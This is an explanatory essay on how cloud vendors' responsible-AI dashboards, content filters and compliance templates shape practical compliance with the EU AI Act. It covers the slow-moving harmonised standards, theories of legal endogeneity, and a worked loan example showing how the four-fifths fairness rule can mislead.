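# How cloud vendors' toolkits become the working definition of responsible AI compliance

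## What the toolkits are and what the claim says

Responsible AI is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, safety, privacy and accountability in AI systems. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computing platforms on which many firms build these systems. They also offer tools for doing this work and proving it was done. The tools are dashboards, content filters and compliance templates, and together they make up a vendor toolkit.

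The suspicion is that these toolkits have become a de facto standard, one that people follow in practice although no law or standards body has adopted it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which tested twelve publicly available tools of a related kind, describes compliance software as "becoming part of the practical infrastructure through which regulation is interpreted". Whether that holds for the cloud vendors' tools depends on the steps that lead from the text of a law to the records in an auditor's file.

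### From a legal duty to an auditor's opinion

A bank in the European Union that wants a model to score loan applicants faces legal duties under the EU AI Act, much as a firm that wants to rank job applicants does. Credit assessment and employment are both among the Act's high-risk uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A high-risk system needs technical documentation and a quality management system, among other things. The Act splits the duties between a provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scoring model holds both roles, while a bank that buys one is only the deployer. After a 2026 amendment, these duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade association,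 so the bank is preparing its file now with whatever tools it can find.

The Act's wording is too general for an engineer to work from, and standards bodies supply some of the missing detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Neither document sets a maximum gap between a bank's approval rates for men and women.

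Someone therefore has to turn the standard into controls. A control is a specific safeguard or procedure that an organisation says it has in place and that another person can check. For the bank, one control might be that data scientists compare the model's error rates for men and women before each release and a named manager signs the result. The bank's compliance team may write the controls itself or pay an integrator, meaning a consultancy or IT firm that builds and configures AI systems on a vendor's platform. The cloud provider offers both of them a ready-made list of controls.

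The next step is to gather evidence. The data scientists run their comparison and keep the output, and the cloud platform automatically stores logs and settings. Microsoft suggests that customers attach the PDF scorecard from its dashboard to their compliance reports, and it says the intended users include people who review models with regulators and auditors. Some evidence is out of the bank's reach. If the bank builds on another company's language model, that developer usually controls the training data and the safety-testing records. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) puts this problem at the centre of its account of AI accountability.

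Last, an auditor compares the evidence with a criterion and gives an opinion. Under Article 43 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including those for hiring and lending, assess their own conformity through "internal control". This procedure doesn't involve a notified body, the independent assessor used elsewhere in European product law. The bank may still bring in an outside auditor, for example because it wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a business partner insists on a report. A regulator may also ask for the file later. Until an outside auditor or a regulator asks for the evidence, the standard in practice is whatever satisfies the bank's own compliance team.

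### The three families of tool

The Responsible AI dashboard in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning computes and displays measures of a model's accuracy, errors and fairness, along with reasons for its outputs. Amazon's counterpart, SageMaker Clarify, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. *Clarify availability change*, from Amazon's cloud arm AWS, advises customers to compute the same bias metrics themselves, since these are "published, industry-standard formulas". Google Cloud's *Introduction to model evaluation for fairness* describes the fairness metrics Google offers, but Google Cloud will shut down a companion product, Vertex Explainable AI, on 16 March 2027. Since two of the three vendors are withdrawing products, any standard that is forming probably consists more of the formulas than of the software.

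A content filter, which vendors also call a "guardrail", is a classifier that scores what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what passes a set threshold. The products are Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor. They suit systems that read or write free text, so the bank's customer chatbot could use one, but a scoring model that turns a table of incomes and debts into a number has no free text to filter. Microsoft nevertheless tells compliance teams, in general terms, that to meet new regulatory requirements organisations "need to create guardrails to detect and block harmful content". This is Microsoft's own interpretation of the law, and it sells Azure AI Content Safety to meet that need.

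A compliance template is a list of controls, mapped to a law or standard, that a customer works through inside the vendor's software. Microsoft Purview Compliance Manager has templates for the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and a further ISO standard on AI risk. AWS Audit Manager includes a generative AI framework, which had 110 controls when AWS extended it to a second of its AI services (AWS, 2024). Audit Manager closed to new customers on 30 April 2026. Google has its Recommended AI Controls framework. *Audit smarter* (Khurana and Bhangale, 2025), written by two Google Cloud product managers, presents this framework as a replacement for manual checklists, with software that collects the evidence and produces a report for external auditors with one click.

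Toolkits were tied to compliance before the AI Act. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of how AI ethics toolkits frame the work of ethics, found that several of them treated ethics as following the law. One toolkit cited the US federal guidelines on employee selection.

The toolkits have considerable benefits. Microsoft argues that careful engineering is "tedious, manual, and time-consuming without the right tooling". Without the toolkits, a small lender with a handful of data scientists would have to write every test itself or, more likely, skip some. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from Britain's national responsible-AI research programme, reports that small and medium-sized firms lack the time, money and expertise for assurance and can find its cost disproportionate. Even the twelve checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment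 of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* made a first attempt at compliance easier, though the study found them unreliable for anything beyond orientation. Shared formulas also let an outsider compare one bank's model with another's.

On this benign view, a vendor toolkit resembles payroll software, since a company that uses payroll software has not let the software firm write the tax code. The comparison is partly fair, but tax law sets rates, so anyone can check whether the software applied them correctly. AI law mostly lacks such figures. Where it requires only "appropriate measures" against bias, there is no legal standard precise enough to check the toolkit's figure against.

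### Three claims of increasing strength

People who say that vendor toolkits define compliance may mean any of three things:

1. Wide use: many firms that build or buy AI systems run the vendors' tools.
2. Sufficiency: firms treat a good result in the tool as enough.
3. Criterion: auditors or regulators treat the tool's checks as the test that a system has to pass.

The claims about wide use and sufficiency need separate evidence. If every bank in Europe ran a dashboard and then did much more testing, the claim about wide use would be true but the claim about sufficiency would be false.

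Wide use is a question for counting. The vendors' own usage records would settle it, and a representative survey of firms would be the next best thing. Published research points in two directions. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and concluded that firms increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines. RAi UK, looking at a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools that the OECD had compiled, found little evidence that firms use any of them widely. Part of the conflict may come from what each was looking at, since a catalogue can fill up with tools that no practitioner ever mentions to a researcher. Neither result isolates the cloud vendors' products. And 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, which is a good way to learn how a team uses a tool and a poor way to learn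 how many teams do. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.)

To judge sufficiency, one would want to see what a team tested before release, what it left out, and whether a good score ended the discussion. That requires an observer inside the firm. Only three of the studies that Deng and colleagues collected used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. RAi UK warns of "checkbox compliance", but it bases the warning largely on a workshop and a reading of existing toolkits, and offers no measurements.

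Burnat and Davidson's theoretical model shows why a firm might stop at the visible requirement. In the model, an AI vendor chooses how open to inspection its system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Customers insist on a minimum level of openness, and the vendor goes no further than this because more openness costs money and raises the chance of a penalty. Spending on harm reduction depends on how likely detection is. Customers who cannot easily switch vendors gain little from catching a fault, so they monitor less, detection becomes less likely and the vendor spends less. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible minimum but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

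In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, it falls only to 0.37. Lower switching costs bring it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these parameters for illustration, so the example shows that the sufficiency claim is coherent but doesn't show how often it is true. The vendor they model also sells the AI system, so the argument applies most directly where one cloud company supplies the AI model, the platform and the tools for inspecting them.

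Evidence for the criterion claim would have to come from auditors' working papers, certification rules, or a regulator's decision that accepts a vendor's score as proof. For whole frameworks, the available signs count against the claim. Google Cloud's own advisers report that most organisations they work with draw on a mix of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The assessment firm Coalfire also used the NIST and ISO documents when it examined Google Cloud's AI commitments. But auditors check controls rather than the framework itself, and whoever wrote the framework may not have written those controls.

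### Gathering evidence and setting the criterion

A vendor's tool can supply the evidence for an audit, the criterion, or both. In a Google Cloud example, an invented college's model accepts 50 of the 60 Californian applicants whom admission experts would accept, and all 20 such Floridians, a difference of about 17 percentage points. That difference is evidence, but deciding whether it is too large requires a criterion. The same is true of most of the toolkit. *Beyond the Prompt, Part 5* (2026), a comparison of the three clouds by the software consultancy NimblePros, observes that their safety, grounding and fairness tools all return a score. The vendor supplies only evidence if the bank's risk committee decides which score passes, but it also sets the criterion if the bank leaves a default threshold in place because nobody thought to change it.

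Some templates are designed to check customers against the vendor's own recommendations. The 110 controls in Amazon's framework check whether a customer follows "AWS recommended best practices". Google Cloud offers reports that demonstrate adherence to "Google-recommended controls" to internal and external auditors. Its published control list for its AI platform includes the entry "Enable Model Armor". A customer that used a better filter from another company instead would presumably fail to meet that control.

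Microsoft's template for the EU AI Act is a harder case because its criterion is public law, but Microsoft compiled the list of controls that represents the law in the software. Google's product works similarly. Its frameworks, as Google Cloud defines them, can include a mapping between the platform's technical controls and regulatory controls. Through such a mapping, a vendor can end up setting the criterion without anyone having decided that it should.

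Vendors sometimes disclaim the role. AWS warns that the templates it now recommends in place of Audit Manager contain only the technical controls that its software can evaluate. For PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, they omit some of the controls an organisation must meet to pass an audit, and no automated rule checks that the organisation has written down its security policies. A compliance officer who sees only the compliance score on the dashboard, and not this warning, might mistake the score for the result of an audit.

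Auditors have their own reason to prefer the vendor's list. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audit standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, draws on the principle that audit requirements must be verifiable or observable conditions, so that an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion. An auditor short of time will find it much easier to sign "The filter is on", which easily meets that standard, than "The bank has taken appropriate measures against discrimination", which does not.

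## Why the law leaves vendors room to define compliance

The EU AI Act itself uses phrases that are hard to audit, such as "appropriate measures." Its requirements for data governance (Article 10) and human oversight (Article 14), which will cover the bank's loan-scoring model, depend on terms that the bank can't apply until someone decides what they mean for credit scoring.

### The open words in Articles 10 and 14

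Article 10 concerns the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Suppose that people under 25 make up 4 per cent of the bank's past borrowers and 9 per cent of its current applicants. Article 10 gives no figure for judging whether 4 per cent is sufficient, and it doesn't specify whether the bank should compare its borrowers with its applicants or with all adults in the country. Completeness is even harder to judge, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, so its records on everyone it refused lack the outcome that the model has to predict. The bank could fill the gap by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but it is unclear whether "the best extent possible" requires this.

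Providers must also examine their data for biases that are likely to damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. The Act doesn't say which measure of bias to use. *Standardised bias*, an article on the role of Europe's standards bodies, notes that Article 10 sets out principles and leaves much of the technical detail to standard-setting. The rules on sensitive data are a little more specific. A bank that wants to know whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group may need to record ethnicity, which the Act permits only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as timely deletion. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to more firms, though it doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

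Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), override the output and stop the system. The last two abilities were the least in doubt, and they are easy to build and document, since a bank can add a button and log each press. But if a loan officer handles 200 scores a day and overrides one a month, the log would look the same whether the model was excellent and the officer attentive, or the officer had stopped reading the scores in the first week.

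Since 1985, European lawmakers have deliberately confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The method suits toys, where a standard can specify how flammable a fabric may be. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of AI standard-setting by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the AI Act is the first law to use this method for fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked the group how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards".

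### Where the harmonised standards stand

For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to do that translating. They gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then becomes a harmonised standard and carries a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A finished standard has no such effect until it is cited. Firms may prove compliance without harmonised standards, but this is impractical for most of them, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

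A good standard could give the bank much of what Articles 10 and 14 leave out. The Commission uses a checklist to review whether drafts have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. When officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

People who have worked on the standards doubt that the standards will ensure particular outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who was long involved in standard-setting, expects that a company could complete every required step for finding and treating bias without removing the harm. A finished bias standard might therefore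 specify which checks the bank should run but not how large a gap is acceptable.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, give the status of the draft standards as of July 2026. The quality management standard has progressed since then.

| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
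| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026, consultation expected in September |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026, consultation expected in September |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |

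Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the date of the citation. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the Act. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, the subject of Article 17. The standards the bank would rely on for Articles 10 and 14 were the furthest behind.

The Commission also considered using an existing international standard for Article 17, and it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a bank no presumption of conformity, even though Microsoft lists templates for both the standard and the AI Act.

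CEN and CENELEC have tried to go faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, they can skip the final formal vote on a draft if the consultation goes well and deal with any comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The quality management standard still went through a formal vote.

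### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, when no harmonised standard was in place. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Stand-alone systems such as the bank's now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisors and assessment bodies. The law firm Cooley (2026) treats the missing standards as the main reason stand-alone systems were given more time.

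A system already on the market by the new date falls under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. That gives providers a reason to launch early. For some systems, the checks a firm chooses now may therefore be the only ones it ever makes against these parts of the Act.

Vendors were selling templates for the Act before the standards were finished and before the Omnibus took effect. The bank's compliance officer therefore had a list of controls to work through while the official reading of Article 10 was still a committee draft. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate on them, and outsiders can comment during the public consultation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It had no plans to write "common specifications", which Article 41 of the Act allows as a substitute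 when standards fall short, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

In one place the Omnibus comes close to making current technology the legal test. From 2 December 2026, a new ban applies to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers of general-purpose image generators can avoid the ban if they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples include prompt guardrails and content filtering, and it counts safeguards as adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Companies that sell the leading filters strongly influence what the state of the art is, but a provider can't merely cite the product it bought, because the safeguards must also have a demonstrable effect.

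### Who writes the standards

Even if the standards do arrive, vendors may have shaped them from inside the committee. JTC 21 publishes no list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched for people who said online that they belonged to it, and found 143. Of these, 55 per cent worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16 per cent for academia or think tanks, and 9 per cent for civil society.

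The share from large technology firms is much smaller than that headline figure. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, in sectors as different as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter came from US corporations, about 13 people, or 9 per cent of everyone the group identified. Microsoft had four current employees on the committee, Amazon two and Google at least one, and IBM and Huawei had four each. The three big cloud vendors, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, together accounted for roughly one member in twenty.

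Head counts may understate their influence. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country in which it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several representatives, and consultants don't have to declare whose interest they are paid to represent. Shrishak said that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the discussion that follows. If that policy has also shaped the vendor's toolkit, the toolkit would be more likely to fit the standard from the start. These accounts come from interviews with just over ten people, some of them anonymous and several from organisations that want stricter rules, so they are better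 evidence that such things happen than of how often.

The Commission disputes that industry dominates JTC 21. It cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's member list shows only which national body appointed each person. Both counts have weaknesses, since one depends on who advertises their committee work on LinkedIn and the other on who answers a questionnaire, where "independents" could include consultants. The Commission also says that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity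 assessment.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about secrecy. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), so the question of who takes part in developing the standards remains open.

### State laws that reward following a framework

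Some American lawmakers have tied legal protection to compliance with existing frameworks. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant has a defence if it both discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify, though the statute doesn't name it. Since Texas has to prove intent, a lender whose model merely produces unequal results would seldom need the defence.

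As first passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act gave a defence to a firm that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 and has since changed the law, so a lender can't rely on the 2024 wording.

Defences like these make it more valuable to show that one follows a framework, and a template is a convenient way to show it. But they don't define what following a framework means, because "substantially complies" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate measures".

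### How private readings become the law

Sociologists and lawyers studied this problem long before the AI Act. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, developed the theory of legal endogeneity, in which regulated organisations devise symbols of compliance that courts and regulators then accept as compliance. Her book *Working Law* (2016) traces the process through American civil rights law:

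1. Congress bans discrimination at work in 1964 without saying in detail what employers must do.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers tell employers what the ban requires, and often exaggerate the legal danger.
3. Employers adopt visible structures, such as written policies and internal grievance procedures, which spread from firm to firm.
4. Managers recast legal problems as management problems, so that a complaint of discrimination becomes a case of poor communication.
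5. Employees who see the structures are less likely to think that the employer has broken the law, or to sue.
6. Judges begin to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they work.

Edelman, Linda Krieger and other colleagues provided data for the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, inferring from a structure's mere presence that an employer had not discriminated, without considering whether the structure was adequate. In 1998 the Supreme Court also gave employers a defence in some harassment cases that depends partly on having taken reasonable care. A complaints procedure, which the 1964 Act had not required, helps to show that care.

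AI law fits the early steps well. Articles 10 and 14 are ambiguous, and vendors already tell customers what the law requires, as Microsoft does when it says organisations need guardrails. The spread of the tools is harder to establish because the evidence conflicts on how many firms use them. The final step can't have happened yet for these two articles, because no court can defer to a firm's way of meeting duties that don't apply until December 2027. European lawmakers have also decided in advance where deference should go, by giving the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards. Edelman's judges had no such rule when they drifted into deference. A vendor's score has no status comparable to a harmonised standard, so a vendor that wants a legal presumption for its methods in Europe has to get them through JTC 21 and past the Commission's review.

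In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor also at Berkeley, examined the software that companies buy to manage legal and financial risk. A programmer who automates a broad legal standard has to interpret it, because a computer can only evaluate something more specific, such as a fixed rule or a numerical threshold. Managers tend to see the program's results as objective even though they depend on that interpretation, and they pay less attention to risks that the program doesn't measure. Bamberger connected this habit to the misplaced trust in risk models before the 2008 financial crisis.

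Bamberger's argument about translation carries over almost unchanged, since "effectively overseen" has to become something like "override enabled: yes" before software can check it. His worry about hidden choices applies less well, because vendors publish the formulas for many of their fairness metrics and customers can read the controls in a template. Most users of a bank's risk model couldn't see that much. But a list of controls doesn't show which other readings of the Article its compilers considered and dropped. Bamberger also made a legal argument built on examples, so it explains how software can distort compliance but doesn't measure how often that happens.

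The closest precedent is privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), by the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, draws on interviews with regulators, advocates and people who carry out privacy compliance, including lawyers, engineers and executives. Waldman concluded that privacy law was going through Edelman's process. Companies bought software to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the vendors' staff, many of them engineers with no legal training, had to decide what the regulation required. Their products favoured duties that software could document, such as keeping records and completing assessments, over vaguer ones, such as designing a product to collect less data.

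Privacy compliance closely resembles AI compliance. The GDPR is also a broad European regulation full of words like "appropriate", and the same compliance departments often buy the tools. The cloud vendors' position is more troubling in one respect, because a specialist privacy vendor did not usually run the system its software assessed, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Google may supply the model and the platform as well as the checklist. But Waldman's evidence again comes from interviews. He gathered it when the GDPR was already in force, so his subjects were responding to existing duties, while firms preparing for the AI Act still have a year to change course.

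Defenders of the vendors can reply that someone has to translate the law into specific requirements. A law that covers both loan scoring and medical devices can't set one figure for acceptable bias, and a figure that suited lending in 2026 might be wrong by 2030. If vendors withdrew their templates, each bank would have to do this work itself. Templates also help regulators, because an authority that dislikes the interpretation of Article 14 in a vendor's template can correct the practice of thousands of customers by taking it up with that vendor. This was never possible with the grievance procedures of individual American employers.

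Bamberger himself supplied evidence that open-ended law can work. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), he and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and four European countries, and found the most ambitious privacy programmes in the United States and Germany. They partly credited ambiguous law for the American programmes, because privacy officers who could not be sure what an active regulator would punish had a reason to go beyond the minimum. Waldman objected that this evidence came from privacy officers describing their own programmes. When he interviewed engineers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he found that little of the officers' ambition had reached the people who built the products. Both findings can be true, since a bank could have a thoughtful head of AI governance and a data science team that sees only the checklist.

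Someone has to translate the law into specific controls, but that doesn't make every translator equally acceptable. Although harmonised standards are drafted in secret, they go through public consultation and a review by the Commission, and member states or the European Parliament can formally object to them afterwards. A vendor can revise a template whenever it likes and answers mainly to its customers, who tend to prefer controls they can pass. Vendors have the most room to define compliance while the standards on data, bias and human oversight are missing. They will keep some of that room if the standards prescribe steps without setting thresholds, because customers' software will still need a number.

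## What responsible AI dashboards measure

A bank that needs to measure its software's fairness can use a dashboard or the open-source code behind it. Three well-known tools are Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, IBM's AI Fairness 360, and Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, which takes its fairness measures from the Fairlearn library.

The three tools compute similar formulas, but their prospects differ. Existing customers can keep using Clarify, and AWS still invests in its security and availability but plans no new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* explains that Model Monitor, a companion service, has closed to new customers on the same terms. Microsoft still lists the dashboard and Fairlearn among its responsible AI tools, but that doesn't show how actively anyone develops them. AI Fairness 360 can't close to new customers because anyone may copy the code,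 but its users depend on whoever is willing to fix it.

### A dashboard run, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to check its loan-scoring model before release. To use Microsoft's dashboard, a data scientist registers the model in Azure and supplies a table of past applicants who were not in the training data. One column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict, which here is whether the applicant repaid. Other columns hold the characteristics that divide applicants into groups, such as sex or age. With AI Fairness 360, the user must also specify which outcome is favourable and which group is privileged.

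Every later figure depends on these columns. If the bank never recorded ethnicity, the software can't compare ethnic groups, and the charts for sex and age will look complete without it. A scoring model typically produces a probability of repayment, so the bank must also choose the cut-off for a loan, such as 0.7 or 0.8. Moving the cut-off can change the fairness figures even though the model stays the same.

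The data scientist then picks the dashboard's components. Microsoft's *What is a Responsible AI dashboard?* names five open-source packages behind them. ErrorAnalysis looks for subgroups in which the model makes unusually many mistakes, and InterpretML estimates how much each input contributed to a score. Fairlearn compares the model's results across groups. DiCE searches for small changes to an applicant's data that would flip the decision, and EconML estimates causal effects, such as how a lower debt would change the chance of repayment. *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning* (Minsoo, 2022) also describes a data explorer for checking whether each subgroup has enough cases, which bears directly on Article 10's requirement for "sufficiently representative" data.

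Every component is optional. A team can attach several dashboards to one model, each with a different combination of components, and can show or hide components within each one, according to Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*. Engineers need that freedom because a causal analysis is pointless for many models. But a compliance officer who sees one dashboard can't tell from it what the others contained, or whether the team ran a fairness comparison and chose not to show it.

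The results appear as charts, such as bars that compare accuracy and approval rates between groups, or a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. Clarify runs as a processing job that computes bias metrics and feature attributions and then generates a report, according to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*. Microsoft's dashboard exports the PDF scorecard that the bank can put in its compliance file. These outputs reduce a table of several thousand people to a few pages of figures, and the person who reads them may never have seen the table.

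In May 2026 a contributor to Prowler, an open-source scanner for cloud accounts, proposed a check that would not consider the figures at all. Under the proposal, *SageMaker Clarify processing jobs exist* (2026), the scanner would look for at least one Clarify job in an account and treat its absence as a sign that responsible AI controls are missing. An account would pass even if its only job had found severe bias. This is one person's feature request, so it doesn't show that auditors work this way.

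### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose 400 people apply to the bank, 200 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group is qualified, meaning that they would repay. The model approves the following numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified and approved | 80 | 50 |
| Unqualified and approved | 20 | 32 |
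| Total approved | 100 | 82 |

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant. For example, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the model approves.

- **Selection rate** = P(Ŷ = 1 | G). It is 100/200 = 0.50 for A and 82/200 = 0.41 for B.
- **Disparate impact ratio** = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = 0.41/0.50 = 0.82.
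- **Equal opportunity difference** = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. This compares only the qualified applicants.
- **Equalized odds difference** = the larger of two gaps, ignoring sign: the gap among qualified applicants, |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.30, and the gap among unqualified applicants, |0.32 − 0.20| = 0.12. The result is 0.30.

Many toolkits treat a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 as acceptable, and this model passes. Yet a qualified applicant has an 80 per cent chance of approval in group A and a 50 per cent chance in group B. The ratio doesn't show this difference because it counts all approvals, whether or not the applicants are qualified. If the model had approved only 20 unqualified people in group B, as it did in A, the ratio would have been 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, a fail. It passes because it approved 12 more, who can't repay their loans and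 are probably worse off for having them.

The choice of summary matters even among measures that use the label. AI Fairness 360 also offers a signed average of the gaps among qualified and unqualified applicants. Here it is (−0.30 + 0.12)/2 = −0.09, which looks mild because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel.

*The Arity of Disparity*, a paper on fair lending, uses the term "validity disparities" for differences between groups in how closely outcomes such as approvals track a characteristic such as creditworthiness. The ratio misses these differences. Disparate impact doctrine, the body of American law from which the ratio takes its name, has also largely neglected them and has long compared outcomes such as approval rates instead. In the example, the model is worse at judging people in group B, where only 61 per cent of those approved are qualified, compared with 80 per cent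 in group A.

The ratio can also fail a model that makes no mistakes. Suppose 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B were qualified, and the model approved exactly the qualified people. The equal opportunity and equalized odds differences would both be zero, but the ratio would be 0.40/0.70 = 0.57. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan and the law professor Pauline Kim argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that a four-fifths test is crude and will often flag the wrong practices while missing others that deserve scrutiny. They recommend a combination of measures that draws on the extra information developers have while building a model.

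A dashboard can display the gaps between groups in selection rates and error rates side by side, but the bank still has to choose which gap to prioritise. When the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, no model that does better than chance can equalise both the selection rates and the error rates. Whether the bank should accept unequal approval rates, or accept more mistakes in one group to bring the approval rates together, depends on its legal duties and on what it thinks it owes its applicants.

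### How the four-fifths rule got into software

The 0.8 threshold began as a way to save officials work. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argued in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists had mistaken one enforcement guideline for a whole area of law, and Watkins and Chen (2024) published a later version under the same title. They traced the rule to Californian guidance of 1972. According to one account from the drafting meeting, the drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement consultants couldn't run one. They chose 80 per cent as a compromise between a camp that favoured 70 and another that favoured 90.

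The four-fifths rule appeared in a federal memo in 1974, and federal agencies included it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to sort them. In their questions and answers on the guidelines, the agencies explained that the rule was meant to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and "is not intended as a legal definition".

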